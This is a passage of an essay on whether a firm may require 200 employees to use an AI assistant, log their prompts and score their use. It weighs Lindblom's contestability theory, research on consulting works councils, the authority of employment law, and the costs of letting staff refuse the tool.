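Lindblom starts from the open-ended employment contract. Employers need authority for situations that nobody foresaw when the employee signed, so she cannot have given informed consent to the orders they give then. He imagines a head of department assigning a course on the philosophy of mathematics to a lecturer who has always taught one on Plato. The lecturer may well have a duty to teach it, because she is qualified and the department needs it, but she has not consented to it.

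Explaining the order properly when it comes would not make an employee's consent free, because by then the employer can dismiss her for refusing. Lindblom therefore turns to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a decision is legitimate if the people making it would respond to a challenge, whether or not anyone agreed to it beforehand.

Such a challenge requires an employer that gives its reasons, a safe way for employees to object, and a forum that must hear objections and can change the decision. If all three exist and nobody objects, the decision stands, so the firm would not have to collect 200 signatures each time it updated the assistant.

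Lindblom thinks independent unions do this best. An ombudsman or staff association under the employer's control leaves employees dependent on the power they want to check. He cites Alexander Hamilton's warning that power over people's livelihood is power over their will. Courts are independent, but companies would be hard to run if employees could challenge everyday instructions in court. Lindblom also doubts that giving workers seats on the board is enough, because the board still acts as one body and its interests can differ from Carla's.

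Lindblom's theory treats an uncontested decision as justified, but Ben keeps quiet because he thinks objecting is pointless, and Carla because her appraisal is near. Lindblom sees this problem, which is one reason he wants to protect union members from discrimination. A union can also object to the log without revealing who complained. At a firm with a weak union or none, silence is still poor evidence that staff had a real chance to object.

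An employee may also object, get a hearing and lose. Lindblom says that losing sets back her interests but does not wrong her, because people who agree to be part of a relationship should be prepared to accept a fair way of settling its disputes. This answer again relies on her having taken the job and on what she ought to agree to, the kinds of argument that contestability was supposed to replace. It is convincing for disputes over targets or templates, but much less so if a forum decides that the firm may copy Farid's voice. Lindblom's forum is also good-faith bargaining with no neutral judge, so an employer that can hold out longer than its employees may win with a bad argument.

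For the mandate to be contestable, the firm would have to explain its reasons for the assistant, the log and the score separately, since it may have a good reason for one and none for the others. The score should not affect anyone's pay while it is in dispute, and someone other than the managers who chose the system should have the power to change it. If software also grades the replies, the firm may be unable to explain the score, and managers cannot defend a grade they cannot explain. Managers in an OECD survey named unclear accountability and hard-to-follow logic as their main concerns about algorithmic management.

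### What consultation achieves

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment, with workers in three German manufacturing firms, on whether giving staff a say leads to better systems. The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system and altered it in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted one another about the design and agreed on a version that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

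This is encouraging because it suggests that a firm can have a system that is both useful and tolerable. But the finding rests on participants' judgments, not on months of use. A manager who accepts a slower pace in a simulation gives up no revenue, and employees do not find out whether the firm keeps its word. German firms are also more used to such talks than most. Milanez calls for further experiments with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

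Surveys cover far more people but cannot show cause and effect. *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023) reports on a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers who used AI were 9 percentage points more likely to report better health and safety if their company consulted staff or their representatives about new technology. Cazes warns that being consulted may make people think better of a system that has hardly changed. Companies that consult may also treat their staff better in other ways.

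The workers answered in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so they were describing older systems. The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers in 13 countries, which should allow a better test of whether consultation still makes a difference.

Cazes also cites an earlier OECD finding that working conditions were better where managers talked directly with staff, with or without elected representatives, than where staff had no voice. Having representatives without direct talks was not linked to better conditions, possibly because staff elect representatives where relations with managers are already bad. Still, the finding is a reason for the firm to ask Carla what she thinks as well as consulting her works council.

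In Germany, where the law favours consultation, Weizenbaum Institute researchers interviewed managers in 2025 at 440 companies with at least 50 employees and a works council, along with members of 233 of the councils. According to *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, 53 per cent of the councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35 per cent in planning it, when the firm makes the most important choices. Only 37 per cent of the council members said managers had given them enough information to understand the AI in use, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. About half of the councils had done nothing to build their own knowledge of AI. Many employees with a works council could therefore not get the informed hearing that Lindblom's theory requires.

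Staff may be becoming more willing to use AI, according to the same survey. The share of respondents who rated employees' acceptance as high rose between 2024 and 2025, from 15 to 25 per cent among managers and from 28 to 40 per cent among council members. In the 2024 results, acceptance was linked to the involvement of staff and councils. However, the researchers did not ask the employees themselves, and managers and council members cannot easily tell Ana's enthusiasm from Ben's resignation.

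Milanez's case studies suggest why employers should want to consult workers anyway. Workers who took part in developing and introducing AI worried less about losing their jobs and were more willing to work with it. If consulting the 200 led to a better assistant and fewer sick days, the firm would have good reason to do it again, but it still would not have Carla's permission to show her prompts to a manager.

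### Leaving it to the law

The firm might say it needs no forum of its own, because an elected parliament has already decided what employers may order. Carla has no vote on who manages her, but she is a citizen whose vote on who makes employment law counts as much as the owner's. She obeys tax laws she voted against, and can campaign to change them. On this view, she should accept the firm's lawful instructions in the same way.

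The argument is strong when legislators have addressed the specific practice. Since the 1970s, EU law has required many lorries to carry tachographs, devices that record driving and rest times. Drivers cannot refuse to be recorded, and nobody asks for their consent. Legislators required the device to keep exhausted drivers off the road, and they limited how the authorities may use the data. Drivers who think the rule is unfair still know who made it and why.

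No legislature has made a comparable decision about the firm's assistant. Employment law gives employers a general right to choose tools, but lawmakers passed most of it before such software existed, so they knew no more about it than Farid did when he signed his contract in 2015. A law that permits something also does not show that it is right. Skipping a friend's funeral to watch football is legal, for example. The firm therefore still has to defend the choices the law leaves to it.

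Some of the 200 also have no say in making the law. Daniel depends on a work visa, and people on work visas usually cannot vote in national elections. Yet he would lose more if the firm dismissed him than the others would if they were dismissed.

To rely on democratic authority, the firm would need a law that covers the particular practice, states its purpose and limits the data. If the 200 took share orders by telephone, EU financial rules would require the firm to record those calls even if Carla objected, partly to protect its clients. But those rules would not authorise the firm to count how often she asked the assistant for help.

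### Making refusal free

The firm could remove the penalty for refusing instead of justifying compulsion. In the EDPB's example of an office film shoot, consent is valid because people who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere and lose nothing. This is harder to arrange for a tool that people use all day.

| What employees would need | What it would cost the firm |
|---|---|
| The same customers, hours and pay if they write replies by hand | Templates, training and support for two ways of working |
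| A target that fits work by hand | Fewer replies, if the assistant really saves time |
| Appraisals that ignore use of the assistant and any speed it adds | An easy way to compare people |
| The right to change their minds at any time | Less certainty in planning shifts and buying licences |
| Line managers who don't know who declined the log | A separate office to handle the choices |

The cost in the second row can be the highest. Suppose a firm has 200 employees, who each serve ten customers an hour with the assistant and eight without it, and 60 of them decline to use it. The firm then serves 1,880 customers an hour instead of 2,000, or 6 per cent fewer, and needs 12 more people with the assistant to make up the difference. If the assistant raised output by only 1.4 per cent, the gain that executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected for their firms as a whole, the same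 60 refusals would reduce output by less than half a per cent. Refusals are expensive only if the tool is very useful, so an employer that says it cannot afford them ought to have evidence of a large gain.

With these changes, refusing carries no penalty, so the firm is making an offer rather than imposing a mandate, and the 140 who accept can consent to it. Some employers might still say the assistant is compulsory but exceptions are possible, so it is better to judge the policy by what has happened to the people who declined.

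If the firm let employees opt out of the log but not the assistant, it would lose only data about people who did not want to be watched, a much smaller burden than running two ways of working. It would still need a justification other than consent for requiring the assistant, such as fewer wrong answers for customers.

Being free to refuse protects people less well from what their colleagues do. Tamera Sternberger at Yale lost her drafting work even though she did not use the university's assistant. At the firm, the 140 might take over all the simple enquiries and leave the 60 with the angriest customers. If the firm later needed fewer people, it would be tempted to keep the faster ones. It could promise to share out the enquiries fairly and to ignore speed when choosing whom to dismiss, but keeping that promise would cost more each time the assistant improved.

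Eventually there may be no equivalent task left to offer. If the assistant can answer almost every enquiry alone, paying 60 people to write replies by hand would be a job guarantee like the one New York's printers won in 1974. The firm could reasonably end the arrangement with fair notice and help for those affected. The same reasoning does not apply to the named log or to copies of people's voices. Letting Carla refuse to have her prompts read does not become more expensive as the assistant gets better at answering customers, so the firm could keep offering her that choice for as long as she works there.
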